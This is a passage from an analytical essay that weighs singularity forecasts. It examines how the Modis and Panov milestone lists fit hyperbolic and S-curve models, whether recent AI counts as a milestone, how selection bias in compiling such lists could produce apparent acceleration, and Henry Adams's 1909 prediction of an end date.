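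An R² of 0.999 is weak evidence about the present, however, because the rates in the list span eight powers of ten, and an error by a factor of two in the latest interval barely changes the R². The fit also constrains the singular date only loosely. For the interval that began in 1950, the formula gives 38 years if the singular date is 2029 and 46 years if it is 2045. The actual interval was 45 years, which fits the later date better, but the 50-year interval that began in 1900 fits the earlier date better.

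Korotayev also compared a second list, compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Its "phase transitions" run from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 marking the end of the final interval. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work, and at first they shared no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 27 were Russian works or Russian translations. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Yet the best fit to Panov's list was 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, which has almost the same curve and singular date as the fit to Modis's list.

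Korotayev writes that he had strong doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates, and began to take them seriously only when he saw how closely the curves agreed. The agreement shows that the hyperbolic shape does not come from one compiler's idiosyncrasies, but a habit that both compilers shared, such as recency bias, could still have produced it.

The date of the singularity is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Panov used another method on his own list and got 2004. Modis's exponential, fitted to nearly the same milestones as Korotayev's hyperbola, ends around 2021 or 2022. Changing the method moves the date by 23 years in Panov's case and by seven or more in Modis's. Korotayev interprets 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, after which change will slow down, rather than as the date of a singularity. He thinks the slowdown began some decades before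 2029.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) offer a possible explanation for the hyperbola and another reason to doubt the singularity it predicts. They assume that each new milestone comes from combining earlier ones. Every addition then multiplies the number of possible combinations, and with it the pace, by a constant factor, which they estimate at 1.67 for Modis's list. In continuous time this produces the kind of hyperbola that Korotayev found, but in discrete steps the number of milestones, though it still grows explosively, is finite at every date. The two versions diverge more as the singular date approaches, so they warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

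### How many milestones were due

With Korotayev's formula, we can replace "overdue" with a probability. The expected number of milestones in a period is the rate added up over that period. For a rate of C/(t* − t), this is C × ln(x₁/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the years left until t* at the start and end of the period. Between 1995 and the start of December 2026, the time left until 2029 shrinks from 34 years to 2.08, so the expected number is 2.054 × ln(34/2.08), or about 5.7.

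If milestones arrive independently and at random at this changing rate, the chance of seeing none when n are expected is e^(−n). For n = 5.7 it is about 0.3 per cent, so if nothing since 1995 qualifies, that is strong evidence against the formula with its date of 2029.

A defender can move the singular date sixteen years later, to 2045, the year that Kurzweil derives from the price of computing. If the coefficient stays at 2.054, the time left shrinks from 50 years in 1995 to 18.08 now, and the expected number of milestones since 1995 drops to 2.1. The chance of seeing none is then about 12 per cent, which counts against the forecast but is far from refuting it. The outcome of the test therefore depends on a sixteen-year change in the date, which is tiny compared with the ten billion years that the scale covers.

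The coefficient itself is too high for this purpose. Korotayev takes the inverse of a whole interval and assigns it to the moment when the interval begins, when the singular date is still furthest away. Used as a counting rule for the past, his formula gives 40 milestones between the origin of the Milky Way and 1995, and the list has 26. A coefficient of 1.33 gives the right number. With that correction, the expected count since 1995 is 3.7 for a singular date of 2029 and 1.4 for 2045:

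| Singular date | Coefficient | Milestones expected, 1995 to December 2026 | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.054 | 5.7 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2029 | 1.33 | 3.7 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 2045 | 2.054 | 2.1 | 12% | 38% |
| 2045 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 26% | 61% |

Random arrival is only a convenient assumption, and here it makes the 2029 date look more plausible than it should. On a logarithmic scale the milestones are spaced far more evenly than random events would be, partly because Modis identified them as separate peaks in a logarithmic histogram. On average, the time left until 2029 shrinks by a factor of 2.1 from one milestone to the next. In the longest gap, between the first stone tools and the emergence of Homo sapiens, it shrank by a factor of 4. Since 1995 it has shrunk by a factor of 16. If the singular date is 2045 instead, the factor since 1995 is only 2.8, which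 several earlier gaps exceeded.

A more serious weakness is that the formula puts about three of the 5.7 missing milestones after the start of 2020, leaving little time to judge them. If the count stops at the end of 2019, 2.7 milestones were due and the chance of seeing none rises to 6.5 per cent. Panov's list, which has a singular date of 2027, shows how absurd this becomes near that date. His curve gives 6.8 milestones between 1991 and the start of 2026 and almost five more in the following eleven months. No historian could recognise turning points that quickly, and the warning by Bellina and colleagues about continuous curves applies most strongly to these months.

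These percentages measure how surprising an empty record would be if a particular curve were right, not the probability that the singularity forecast is true. The curve comes from a list with all the weaknesses that Modis admits.

### Whether AI is the missing milestone

The first column of percentages also depends on no milestone having arrived since 1995. The obvious candidate is the wave of AI systems that began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Modis has changed his mind about it. In 2020 and 2022, he suggested that AI might form part of the milestone due in 2033, together with robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable in importance to the Internet.

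Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates it to 2023 and puts big data and social media in the same cluster. In 2012, someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was just as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

The new list is shorter, with 14 milestones starting at the domestication of fire, and some of the old dates have changed. Fire moves from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and Homo sapiens from 555,000 to 300,000, reversing their order. The latest intervals between milestones are now 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and Modis still sees a slowdown in them. His new bell curve peaks between the Internet and AI, closer to AI. He uses it to place the next milestone around 2050, perhaps a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and expects it to add less complexity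 than AI did.

The slowdown is hard to see in the intervals themselves. They stalled at 46 years and then shrank by two fifths, much as they had resumed shrinking after earlier stalls. The new bell curve fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but it has three adjustable constants, and four points effectively determine it because the other nine of the thirteen scores are less than a tenth of the largest. His earlier curve peaked in the mid-1990s, and adding one milestone moved the peak into the present century.

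If AI counts as a milestone, neither of the original forecasts was accurate. It arrived in late 2022, about 27 years after 1995, which is 13 years later than the exponential fit predicted and 11 years earlier than the logistic fit predicted. The logistic fit was somewhat closer, especially in proportion: the actual interval was about twice the 14 years given by the exponential fit and about 70 per cent of the 38 given by the logistic. But a single interval almost halfway between the two forecasts is weak support for either.

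Even if AI counts as a milestone, a singular date of 2029 does not fit. The time left until that date fell from 34 years in 1995 to 6 in late 2022, a factor of more than 5, which is still larger than for any gap between milestones on the list. A singular date of 2045 fits much better. The time left until then fell from 50 years to 22, a factor of 2.3, and the average between milestones for that date is 2.1. An AI milestone in late 2022 was therefore almost exactly on time for a hyperbola that ends in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted. He chose that year long before 2022 and on other grounds, so it was not picked to make AI fit. But this result holds only if AI belongs on the list with the Renaissance and nuclear energy.

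### Who could decide, and when

Modis's definition of importance can't be used to decide whether AI is a milestone, because it multiplies change by the time until the next milestone, and nobody knows when the one after AI will come. He has to choose the milestones by judgement before he can calculate their scores. His judgement that AI qualifies is some evidence, since accepting it meant giving up his claim that no milestone had arrived. But he is one person with a published forecast, and he knows how each choice affects the curve.

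A better procedure would repeat what he did around 2000 with people who have no stake in the result. A researcher would collect new timelines from historians, biologists, museums and encyclopaedias without telling the compilers their purpose, sort the events into the same logarithmic buckets, and check whether a separate peak appears in the 2020s. The researcher would have to fix the rules for grouping events before anyone looked at the outcome.

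How long to wait before judging whether AI is a milestone depends on the precedent. Modis added the Internet to his list when, by his dating, it was five years old. By that standard, timelines compiled from 2028 onward could be used to judge AI. But Modis may have admitted the Internet too easily, and if so, judging AI equally early would repeat the mistake. It would be fairer to judge both with the same hindsight. The Internet was 27 years old when ChatGPT appeared, and AI, dated from ChatGPT, will reach that age around 2050.

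By then the compilers may also have regrouped the earlier events, for example by treating the transistor, the Internet and AI as stages of one computing revolution. Panov did something close to this when he placed a single information revolution at 1950. The list would then have no milestone after 1950, and the present interval would already be 76 years long, following one of 50 years. That would be strong evidence of a slowdown, but it would come only from reclassifying the events.

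If AI counts as the latest milestone, the date of the next one offers an earlier check. A straight line through the logarithms of the thirteen intervals in the new list, the equivalent of Modis's old exponential, gives a next milestone in 2028 or 2029. A hyperbola that ends in 2045 gives one around 2034, and Modis's bell curve gives one around 2050. Major events in the early 2030s would favour the hyperbola, unless historians group AI and whatever follows it into a single cluster. The date of a cluster is the average of its events' dates, so this one could well fall near 2033, where Modis's first bell curve had put it.

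## Whether lists of milestones measure acceleration at all

Counting the predicted milestones that did not occur makes sense only if the list measures the pace of change, but it may instead reflect how people divide up the past. Anyone who fits the whole history of the universe on one page has to leave out far more of the distant past than of the last century. If compilers omit steadily more events the further back they go, their lists will show accelerating change even where change was steady.

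### How a selection rule produces a hyperbola

Suppose that a compiler working in year P keeps the same number of events, k, from each tenfold stretch of time before P: k events from 10 to 100 years ago, k from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on. The number of listed events between x₁ and x₂ years old is then k × log₁₀(x₂/x₁). At an age of x years, this comes to 0.434k/x events per year, where 0.434 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. An event in year t has an age of P − t, so

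events per year = 0.434k/(P − t)

This is the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the canonical milestones, except that its singular date is P, the year the compiler made the list. The derivation holds whatever the real pace of change, as long as each stretch contains at least k events to choose from.

Take two compilers, one working in 1900 and the other in 2000, who both choose events so that each is half as old as the one before:

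| Age of the event in years | List made in 1900 | List made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 300 | 400 |
| 800 | 1100 | 1200 |
| 400 | 1500 | 1600 |
| 200 | 1700 | 1800 |
| 100 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 50 | 1850 | 1950 |
| 25 | 1875 | 1975 |

Both compilers find that each interval is half as long as the one before. The first would conclude that history is converging on 1900, and the second on 2000. The first list has three milestones in the nineteenth century (1800, 1850 and 1875), while the second has only one (1800).

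If history really had accelerated towards a singularity in 2000, a careful compiler in 1900 would have recorded milestones in 400, 1200, 1600 and 1800. Because the intervals halve, from 800 to 400 to 200 years, the compiler would have forecast a singularity in 2000, a century ahead. Careful compilers working at other times would have forecast the same date. If the hyperbolic pattern came instead from how compilers select milestones, the forecast date would depend on when the list was compiled.

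The canonical milestones follow the selection rule closely for most of their range. The table counts them by age, with an event that falls exactly on a boundary in the older group:

| Years before 2000 | Canonical milestones |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
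| 10 million to 100 million | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 |
| 10 billion or more | 2 |

From a century ago to ten billion years ago, the list averages exactly three events per tenfold stretch of time. A compiler who deliberately spread events evenly over a logarithmic timeline would get nearly the same counts. A real hyperbolic trend ending around 2000 would also give these counts, so the table cannot show which of the two produced the list. Only the two most recent rows break the pattern, with fewer events than it predicts.

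### Who raised the objection

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, an unsigned blog post from January 2006, contains essentially this derivation. It suggests that list makers want to cover a very long period and to include recent events so that readers can relate to the list. A logarithmic timeline satisfies both aims. In the post's hypothetical example, someone in 1600 lists as many earth-shattering events for the preceding century as people now list for the twentieth, while a modern compiler reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation".

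The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber reached the same idea after finding a converging pattern himself. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he matched major developments in world history to a series of dates, each half as far from 2040 as the one before. The series starts 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, with modern humans leaving Africa, and runs through agriculture, writing and the printing press to the personal computer. He then told readers to treat the pattern with skepticism. He was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, which gave him a motive to find patterns that suited his hopes.

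Schmidhuber's alternative explanation is that individuals and whole societies follow a general rule of memory, giving equal space to exponentially longer intervals further back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between four and eight. He illustrates this with an imaginary historian in 1525, who notes Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge around 1540. In an update of the paper, Schmidhuber (2012) still asked whether the speed-up was a by-product of the way people allocate memory.

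Research on memory supports the direction of this bias. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) summarises classic findings that people recall the latest items best and judge how important or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Memory Remains* (2016), a study of attention to past events on Wikipedia, cites analyses of web documents in which people remembered the more recent past more vividly. These findings do not establish that attention falls off as 1/age over billions of years. No one has personal memories of the deep past, so the bias there would have to come from textbooks, museum displays and the habits of specialists.

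In *The Singularity*, a post for the Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum (2005) noted that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that paradigm-breaking inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Drum joked that, by this chart, the singularity should already be imminent, but he thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines.

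Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic time axis never reaches the future. He said the chart was meant only "to show that a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past". To extend the trend, he said, one should plot it against ordinary time, as he had done with the adoption of communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone. His reply answers Drum's point about one-week intervals but not the selection objection, which disputes whether the chart shows past acceleration. The adoption times are separate evidence and cover little more than a century.

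Kelly reproduced Drum's extended chart on The Technium to support his claim that Franklin would have found the singularity due in 1800. The claim is true if milestones are chosen by the selection rule. If they instead follow a real hyperbola that ends in 2029, with the corrected coefficient of 1.33, milestones around 1800 came about 170 years apart, and Franklin could have seen from a complete list compiled that year that the end lay far in the future. Kelly assumes that the selection rule applies without showing that it does.

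Modis, whose list of milestones started much of this debate, played devil's advocate in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter and asked whether there might be no large-scale acceleration at all. Fewer events stand out in society's collective memory the further back people look, and he wrote that this alone would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration. An apparent singularity would then have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

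He did not follow this idea to its conclusion, which is a problem for him as well as for Kurzweil. If milestones cluster near the present because people remember recent events better, the curve cannot predict when the next one is due. The lack of milestones since 1995 would then not be evidence that change has slowed, and his own bell curve would describe how compilers choose milestones. Critics of the singularity cannot use the list as evidence of a slowdown and also dismiss it as an artefact.

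### Many lists with the same bias

Kurzweil defends his composite chart by pointing out that he did not choose its events himself. The chart combines fifteen lists from different scientists and reference works, and the acceleration appears across them. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his thesis, but not an objection that applies to all compilers.

The number of events a compiler lists for a period depends on how many occurred, what share of them compilers in general would include, and the compiler's own quirks. Averaging many lists cancels the quirks but not the bias that compilers share. Suppose history produced exactly one milestone per century, and each compiler always includes the latest, includes the one before it with probability 1/2, the one before that with probability 1/3, and so on. The average list will have 1 event for the latest century, then 0.5, then 0.33,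 which is a hyperbolic rise towards the present even though the true rate is constant. Using 1,500 lists instead of 15 would only make that curve smoother.

Schmidhuber argued that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporaries and so presumably shared a bias that people of earlier ages would not have had. Panov's Russian list has the same limitation, even if its sources were independent, because it dates from the early 2000s.

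Panov's and Modis's lists share few events for much of the deep past, yet they give nearly the same curve. We would also expect this if compilers chose events to fill a logarithmic timeline, because two people could pick different events and still space them similarly. A defender can reply that the deep past had many real turning points and that each compiler chose a different sample of them. Still, agreement on the events would have been better evidence of acceleration than agreement on their spacing.

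Some of the fifteen lists also depend on others. Modis counts thirteen independent timelines on one page of his chapter and twelve on the next. He admits that those twelve "heavily biased" both his own guesses and the dates he added to Boyer's list, so he introduced some of the agreement in his data himself.

Most of the twelve lists came from specialists in one period, so they do not each confirm the whole curve. Combining such lists can create acceleration that none of the compilers reported. For example, a palaeontologist might list ten evenly spaced events for the last 500 million years, an archaeologist ten for the last 500,000 years and a historian ten for the last 5,000. The combined list would have one event per 50 million years in the remote past and more than one every 500 years in recent millennia. This increase comes from the different lengths of time the specialists cover, and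 Modis did not correct for it.

### What goes into each point on the chart

A compiler also has much freedom in choosing which events to include and what counts as one event. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticises Kurzweil's chart for including printing and the personal computer but leaving out art, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the steam engine of classical antiquity. These omissions do not all favour Kurzweil. Adding aircraft, nuclear weapons and the Moon landing would crowd the twentieth century further and make the acceleration look stronger, while adding cave art and the ancient steam engine would fill in the older stretches. Modis's three milestones for the twentieth century cover thirteen separate developments, from radio to the human genome, and a compiler who counted each one would report a pace about four times as fast.

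Broad entries can also hide a poor fit, because when an entry covers many developments, some will fall close to almost any date. Schmidhuber allows an error of not much more than 10 per cent on each date. His entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, therefore has a range of roughly 1336 to 1464. It includes the Mongol empire, the Renaissance, Western printing, the Reformation and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution. But the Mongol empire reached its greatest extent in the thirteenth century and the Reformation began in 1517, both outside that range.

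A recency bias would most undermine Modis's assumption of equal importance. Suppose events occur at a steady rate, events ten times as important are a tenth as common, and an event ten times as old must be ten times as important to make the list. If a compiler keeps 100 events from a century one century back, the same rule leaves 10 from a century ten centuries back. The density of listed events then falls as 1/age, producing the hyperbola even though the true rate never changed. The recent entries on such a list would be less important than the old ones, but Modis's formula can't be used to detect this because it assumes that all entries are equally important.

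The timeline also mixes the formation of a galaxy, the splitting of species and the invention of the transistor, which have no common unit. This also makes the fit look more impressive than it is, because the cosmic and biological milestones lengthen the straight line without helping to determine the date at its end. Modis dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late, because he averages it with later events in its cluster. That error makes almost no difference on a logarithmic chart, but dates that are off by millions of years cannot help decide whether history converges in 2000, 2029 or 2045.

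Most of the biological entries follow our own branch of the tree of life. The biologist PZ Myers pointed out on his blog Pharyngula that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, and that by this measure cows advanced as fast as primates for the first few billion years of Kurzweil's chart. A cow's ancestry runs through mammals, hoofed mammals, ruminants and cattle, each group younger than the one that contains it, much as ours runs through mammals, primates, apes and humans. The groups narrow towards the present because we are tracing one living species backwards. Modis concedes that he deals with an "anthropic Universe" and largely overlooks how change has gone elsewhere, but he argues that only the human point of view counts. That choice may be reasonable for a history of humanity, but it is a poor basis for a law of cosmic evolution.

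Myers's objection has less force for the later part of the chart, because other lineages, such as that of cows, did not invent writing. Evidence that doesn't depend on a list of milestones also shows that technology changed faster in the last ten thousand years than before. For example, archaeologists find stone hand axes of broadly similar design across more than a million years. The selection objection doesn't apply to this kind of evidence. If it is right, however, the spacing of listed events can't measure *how much* faster change became, or fix the date at which a curve would end.

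Finally, Modis merged his 302 events into peaks, which helps to space the milestones evenly. Two peaks in a histogram need a lower bar between them, so milestones must be at least about two bars apart. Because the bars get wider with age, the shortest interval the method can detect is a fixed fraction of the time before the present, perhaps a few centuries in Roman times and tens of millions of years in the age of the dinosaurs.

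The procedure also discards the number of events in each peak, which averages about eleven. If compilers had named 60 events in one tenfold stretch and 15 in another, both could still have come out as three peaks. Merging alone does not produce the curve, because a stretch without events would have no peaks. But once compilers supply enough events everywhere, the number of milestones per stretch depends more on the width of the bars than on history. Modis let the clusters in the dates suggest the bars, so he also had some freedom in choosing them.

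### Henry Adams and the end of thought in 1921

The American historian Henry Adams calculated an end date for history almost a century before Kurzweil. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated January 1, 1909, he applied to human thought the idea of phases from physical chemistry, such as ice, water and steam. In his scheme, a religious phase lasted some 90,000 years. A mechanical phase then began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended around 1900, when electricity and radium overturned the old physics.

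Adams assumed that thought in each phase moved at the square of its speed in the phase before, so each phase lasted the square root of the previous one's length in years. He got 90,000 years for the phase before the mechanical one by squaring the mechanical phase's 300 years, so those two lengths were bound to fit the rule. The electric phase would last √300 years, or about 17.5 by his figure, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of √17.5 years, or about four, would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

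Both dates have passed. The formula was unsound in any case, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months, or five years, and the ethereal phase less than eight months. Thought would then have reached its limit in 1905, more than three years before Adams wrote. Repeated square roots also don't lead to an end date, because further phases would last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and none would be shorter than one year. Adams stopped at 1921 because he had run out of phases, and he was tentative about what would follow. One possibility he mentioned was an indefinitely long stationary period of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen.

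Adams's view of his own time bears on recency bias. He thought that the next generation might regard 1900 as "the sharpest change of direction, taken at the highest rate of speed" that the human mind had ever made. In 1850, he wrote, an average person could follow Darwin, but nobody without training could follow the electrical theory of James Clerk Maxwell. Like Kurzweil in 2005, Adams in 1909 looked back on a long slow past and a steep recent rise, and he put the end 12 years ahead.

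But novelty alone does not explain the turning point Adams chose, because Modis's sources, with ninety years more hindsight, also produced a milestone at 1900, for modern physics, radio and electricity. Only his extrapolation from it failed. His is also a single case, with a handful of phases and a formula he imposed on them, so it illustrates how an end date can depend on when its author was writing, but not how often that happens.

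### Telling selection from history

The selection rule predicts that the singular date will fall in the year a list was compiled, but this does not quite hold for the modern lists. The canonical milestones were compiled in 2000, and their best-fit date is 2029. The best fit for Panov's list is 2027, also more than two decades after he compiled it. Anyone who argues that the curve is purely an artefact has to explain these gaps.

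The gap between 2000 and 2029 depends on very little data. Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.90 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the 26 rates if it ends in 2029, and 99.87 per cent if it has to end in 2000. Most of the difference comes from the interval between 1950 and 1995. Measured from 2000, the age of the latest milestone fell from 50 years to 5 over that interval, a factor of ten, whereas no earlier interval after the Big Bang had a factor above four. If compilers had followed a purely logarithmic rule, they would have put another one or two milestones between 1950 and 1995.

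Compilers may have left out recent inventions because inventions take time to prove their importance. If the gaps between the milestones they choose are proportional to age plus about 29 years, rather than to age alone, selection would produce a singular date about 29 years after the list was compiled. The artefact explanation would then work, but only with an extra assumption chosen to fit. Real acceleration towards the late 2020s explains the same 29 years without that assumption, but it would still have to account for the missing milestones since 1995.

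Comparing lists from different periods could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could collect world histories and chronologies from around 1800, 1850, 1900, 1950 and 2000, reduce each to milestones by the same rules, and estimate a singular date for each. If selection produces the curve, the date should move one year later for every year between the lists, with or without the 29-year lag. If history produces it, the date should stay the same apart from random error. A shift of half a year per year would suggest that both contribute. Early chroniclers did not know the age of the Earth and knew little about other continents, so the comparison would have to use only the regions and centuries that all of them covered.

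The nineteenth century offers a simpler check. If compilers list three milestones for each tenfold increase in age, a compiler in 1900 would list three from 1800 to 1890, which was 10 to 100 years earlier. A compiler in 2000 would list an average of 0.8 from the same period, by then 110 to 200 years in the past. A few dozen old books should be enough to show a fourfold drop. A modern list cut off at 1900 cannot replace these books, because its compilers judged the nineteenth century from 2000.

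Fixed selection rules would prevent researchers from relaxing the standard for recent events. A researcher would define a milestone by some consequence, such as a new source of energy coming to supply a tenth of what a society used, and apply the definition to every period before looking at the dates. Each rule would cover only one kind of change, and the evidence for early periods would be thin. For the biological entries, a taxonomist could list the divisions leading to cows, crows and oak trees. If those divisions cluster towards the present as ours do, the pattern does not measure progress towards technology.

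*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* tests whether the time from each milestone to the next is proportional to the milestone's age, as the selection rule predicts. A straight line fitted to Modis's data gave an R² of 0.7, which a statistician who helped with the argument considered mediocre. On linear axes, the few oldest milestones largely determine the fit. A real hyperbola with a singular date near the present would also pass the test just as well, so the result shows only that selection could explain the list.

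The post does not attribute the whole pattern to selection. An earlier post on the same blog attributed the acceleration of the last two thousand years to population growth, at a rate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people. The later post leaves open how much of the pattern came from population and how much from selection, and suggests that the data are probably too sparse and arbitrary to make finding out worthwhile.

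## Whether an S-curve is the better extrapolation

Milestone lists contain a few dozen uncertain dates, but people have measured many other kinds of growth year by year. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis says the simplest argument against a singularity is that every exponential in a real growth process turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He treats this as a law of nature that applies to both the growth of a rabbit population in a fenced field and the spread of a rumour.

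### A ceiling seven to fourteen times higher

Modis tries to estimate how far a trend that still looks exponential is from its ceiling. When an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's height. At p = 13 per cent, the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15 per cent. Modis thinks nobody could overlook a gap that large, so a trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13 per cent of its ceiling and must rise at least sevenfold to reach it.

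This is only a minimum, because data that follow an exponential perfectly are compatible with a ceiling a million times higher. To get a maximum, Modis uses what he calls infant mortality. He compares a growth process below a tenth of its ceiling to a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height, which rabbits can still eat, and argues that such a process cannot seriously affect society. A trend that is already changing society must therefore be past that point and can grow no more than tenfold.

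He supports this with three cases, in which he asks how far growth had gone at its "knee", the moment when people might have begun to call it explosive. He had used the same three in a review of Kurzweil's book, where Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, reached different figures:

| Growth process | Share of ceiling at the knee, 2006 | Share of ceiling at the knee, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |
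| US oil production, cumulative | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | 12.5% |
| Largest remaining rise he allows | less than 100-fold | 14-fold |

The limit fell from 100 to 14 without any new law or much new data. Modis moved the knee for oil, dropped one of two dates for the population explosion, and expected three more doublings of transistor counts instead of five.

The seedling analogy also conflicts with Modis's own list of milestones, which includes the transistor in the cluster dated to 1950. By Kurzweil's account, the computing power a dollar buys rose several billionfold just between his student days and 2012. The transistor therefore counted as a turning point when a dollar bought less than a billionth of the computing power it bought in 2012. Modis could answer that the early transistor belonged to a separate, smaller S-curve, but the tenfold limit would then apply to one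 technology at a time, which is also what Kurzweil says about S-curves.

### Successive technologies and the curve above them

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeats that each technology follows an S-curve until another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He says the law of accelerating returns concerns a measure that continues through these changes, the number of calculations per second that a constant dollar buys. He argues that transistors per chip describe only one stage, and that the number of internet users has to stop rising when there are no more people to add. GDP, population and nuclear power, he writes, "are not information technologies and have nothing to do with my thesis".

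The reply deals with most of Modis's examples, but it weakens the case for Kurzweil's broader forecast. Modis charted US GDP because *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of it. If the law covers only information technology, it predicts cheaper computing, and Kurzweil needs another argument to show that progress in general doubles every decade.

Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies. He argues that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Italian railways spread in three waves and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, and each set of waves forms one S-curve. Within the large curve, the steps are biggest and last longest near the middle, then become smaller and shorter, with lulls between them. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also observes that innovation in a single field often accelerates and then slows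 as the technology matures, but he leaves open whether global society will do the same.

Modis uses the lengths of the steps to estimate how much of the large curve is left. He puts a technology at 69 per cent of its ceiling when a product generation lasts 70 per cent as long as the longest one, and at 80 per cent when a generation lasts 41 per cent as long. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest. Vista lasted 57 per cent as long as XP, and Windows 7 would last 53 per cent as long as XP if its successor came out in 2012. He concluded that the technology was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s.

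The method works only if XP was the longest-lived version there would ever be. On the rising half of the curve the same relative lengths occur in reverse, so a generation 41 per cent as long as the longest also fits a technology at 20 per cent of its ceiling. A larger difficulty is that Kurzweil takes shorter generations as a sign of acceleration and Modis takes them as a sign of exhaustion, so the length of a generation can't show which of them is right. The relevant measure is how much each generation adds, since Modis's large curve requires the later steps to bring smaller and smaller gains.

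Kurzweil accepts a final ceiling for computing. He derives it from the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, and puts it trillions of times above the level of 2012. Principia Cybernetica Web claims that information and innovation escape the limits on material growth, and so could become infinite for all practical purposes. Kurzweil's calculation is a good reason to doubt this, because computers need matter and energy to store and process information.

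Modis and Kurzweil both expect an S-curve in the end, but they disagree about its height. In 2006 Modis extended Kurzweil's trend for supercomputers to 2045, which gave 6 × 10²³ operations per second. He allowed for less than a hundredfold rise after that, which put the ceiling at about 10²⁵. Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But even Modis's ceiling rules out little besides infinite growth, because a single machine at that level would match a billion human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain.

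Modis doubted that the trend would last until 2045. His main reason in 2012 was that people would stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. The logistic equation does not support this claim about demand. Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level.

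### The record of Modis's other forecasts

If S-curves express a law of nature, they ought to forecast well. Modis's clearest success was his forecast for AIDS in the United States. Using data up to 1988, when some forecasters expected a catastrophe, he predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths and nearly reach that level by 1994. Later data matched this forecast, and deaths declined after 1995.

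His other cases are more mixed. US deaths from car accidents stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the mid-1920s, which Modis interprets as a level that society maintains without knowing it. They fell after 1980, which he attributes to people flying instead of driving. A chart he made in 1988 showed natural gas progressively replacing oil in the world's energy supply, but twenty years later coal had kept some of the share projected for gas. Modis described the gap between coal's actual use and its "naturally declining trajectory" as a source of pressure on the system rather than a failed forecast, and allowing such explanations makes his law hard to refute.

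Modis forced his curve for transistors per microprocessor to level off by the late 2020s, so its good fit is not independent evidence of a ceiling. He called this constraint conservative, since the end dates he cites are earlier: around 2015 from Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, and before 2020 from Kurzweil. Such forecasts had already proved too early. According to Modis, Moore expected five more generations in 1995, which would have ended the trend in 2005 if each generation was a two-year doubling, as Modis assumes. In 2012 Moore still expected three more. Modis inferred that transistor counts would rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level. Doubling every two years would produce an eightfold rise by 2018, but a microprocessor that exceeded it later would also refute his limit, even if doubling had slowed by then.

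Modis also forecast that US economic growth would progressively slow from 2013. An S-curve fitted the GDP data about three times better than an exponential by the chi-square measure, which adds up the squared errors. This is evidence against a constant growth rate, but growth can slow without approaching a ceiling. His curve implies much more than a slowdown. It puts the economy almost at the curve's midpoint, so real output could never rise to much more than twice its level at the time.

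It would take decades to check whether the economy is following an S-curve. Suppose, for illustration, that it was at the curve's midpoint in 2013 and growing by 2 per cent a year. By 2026, growth would have slowed to 1.5 per cent and the economy would be 25 per cent larger than in 2013. With constant growth of 2 per cent, it would be 29 per cent larger. One recession could produce a difference of that size.

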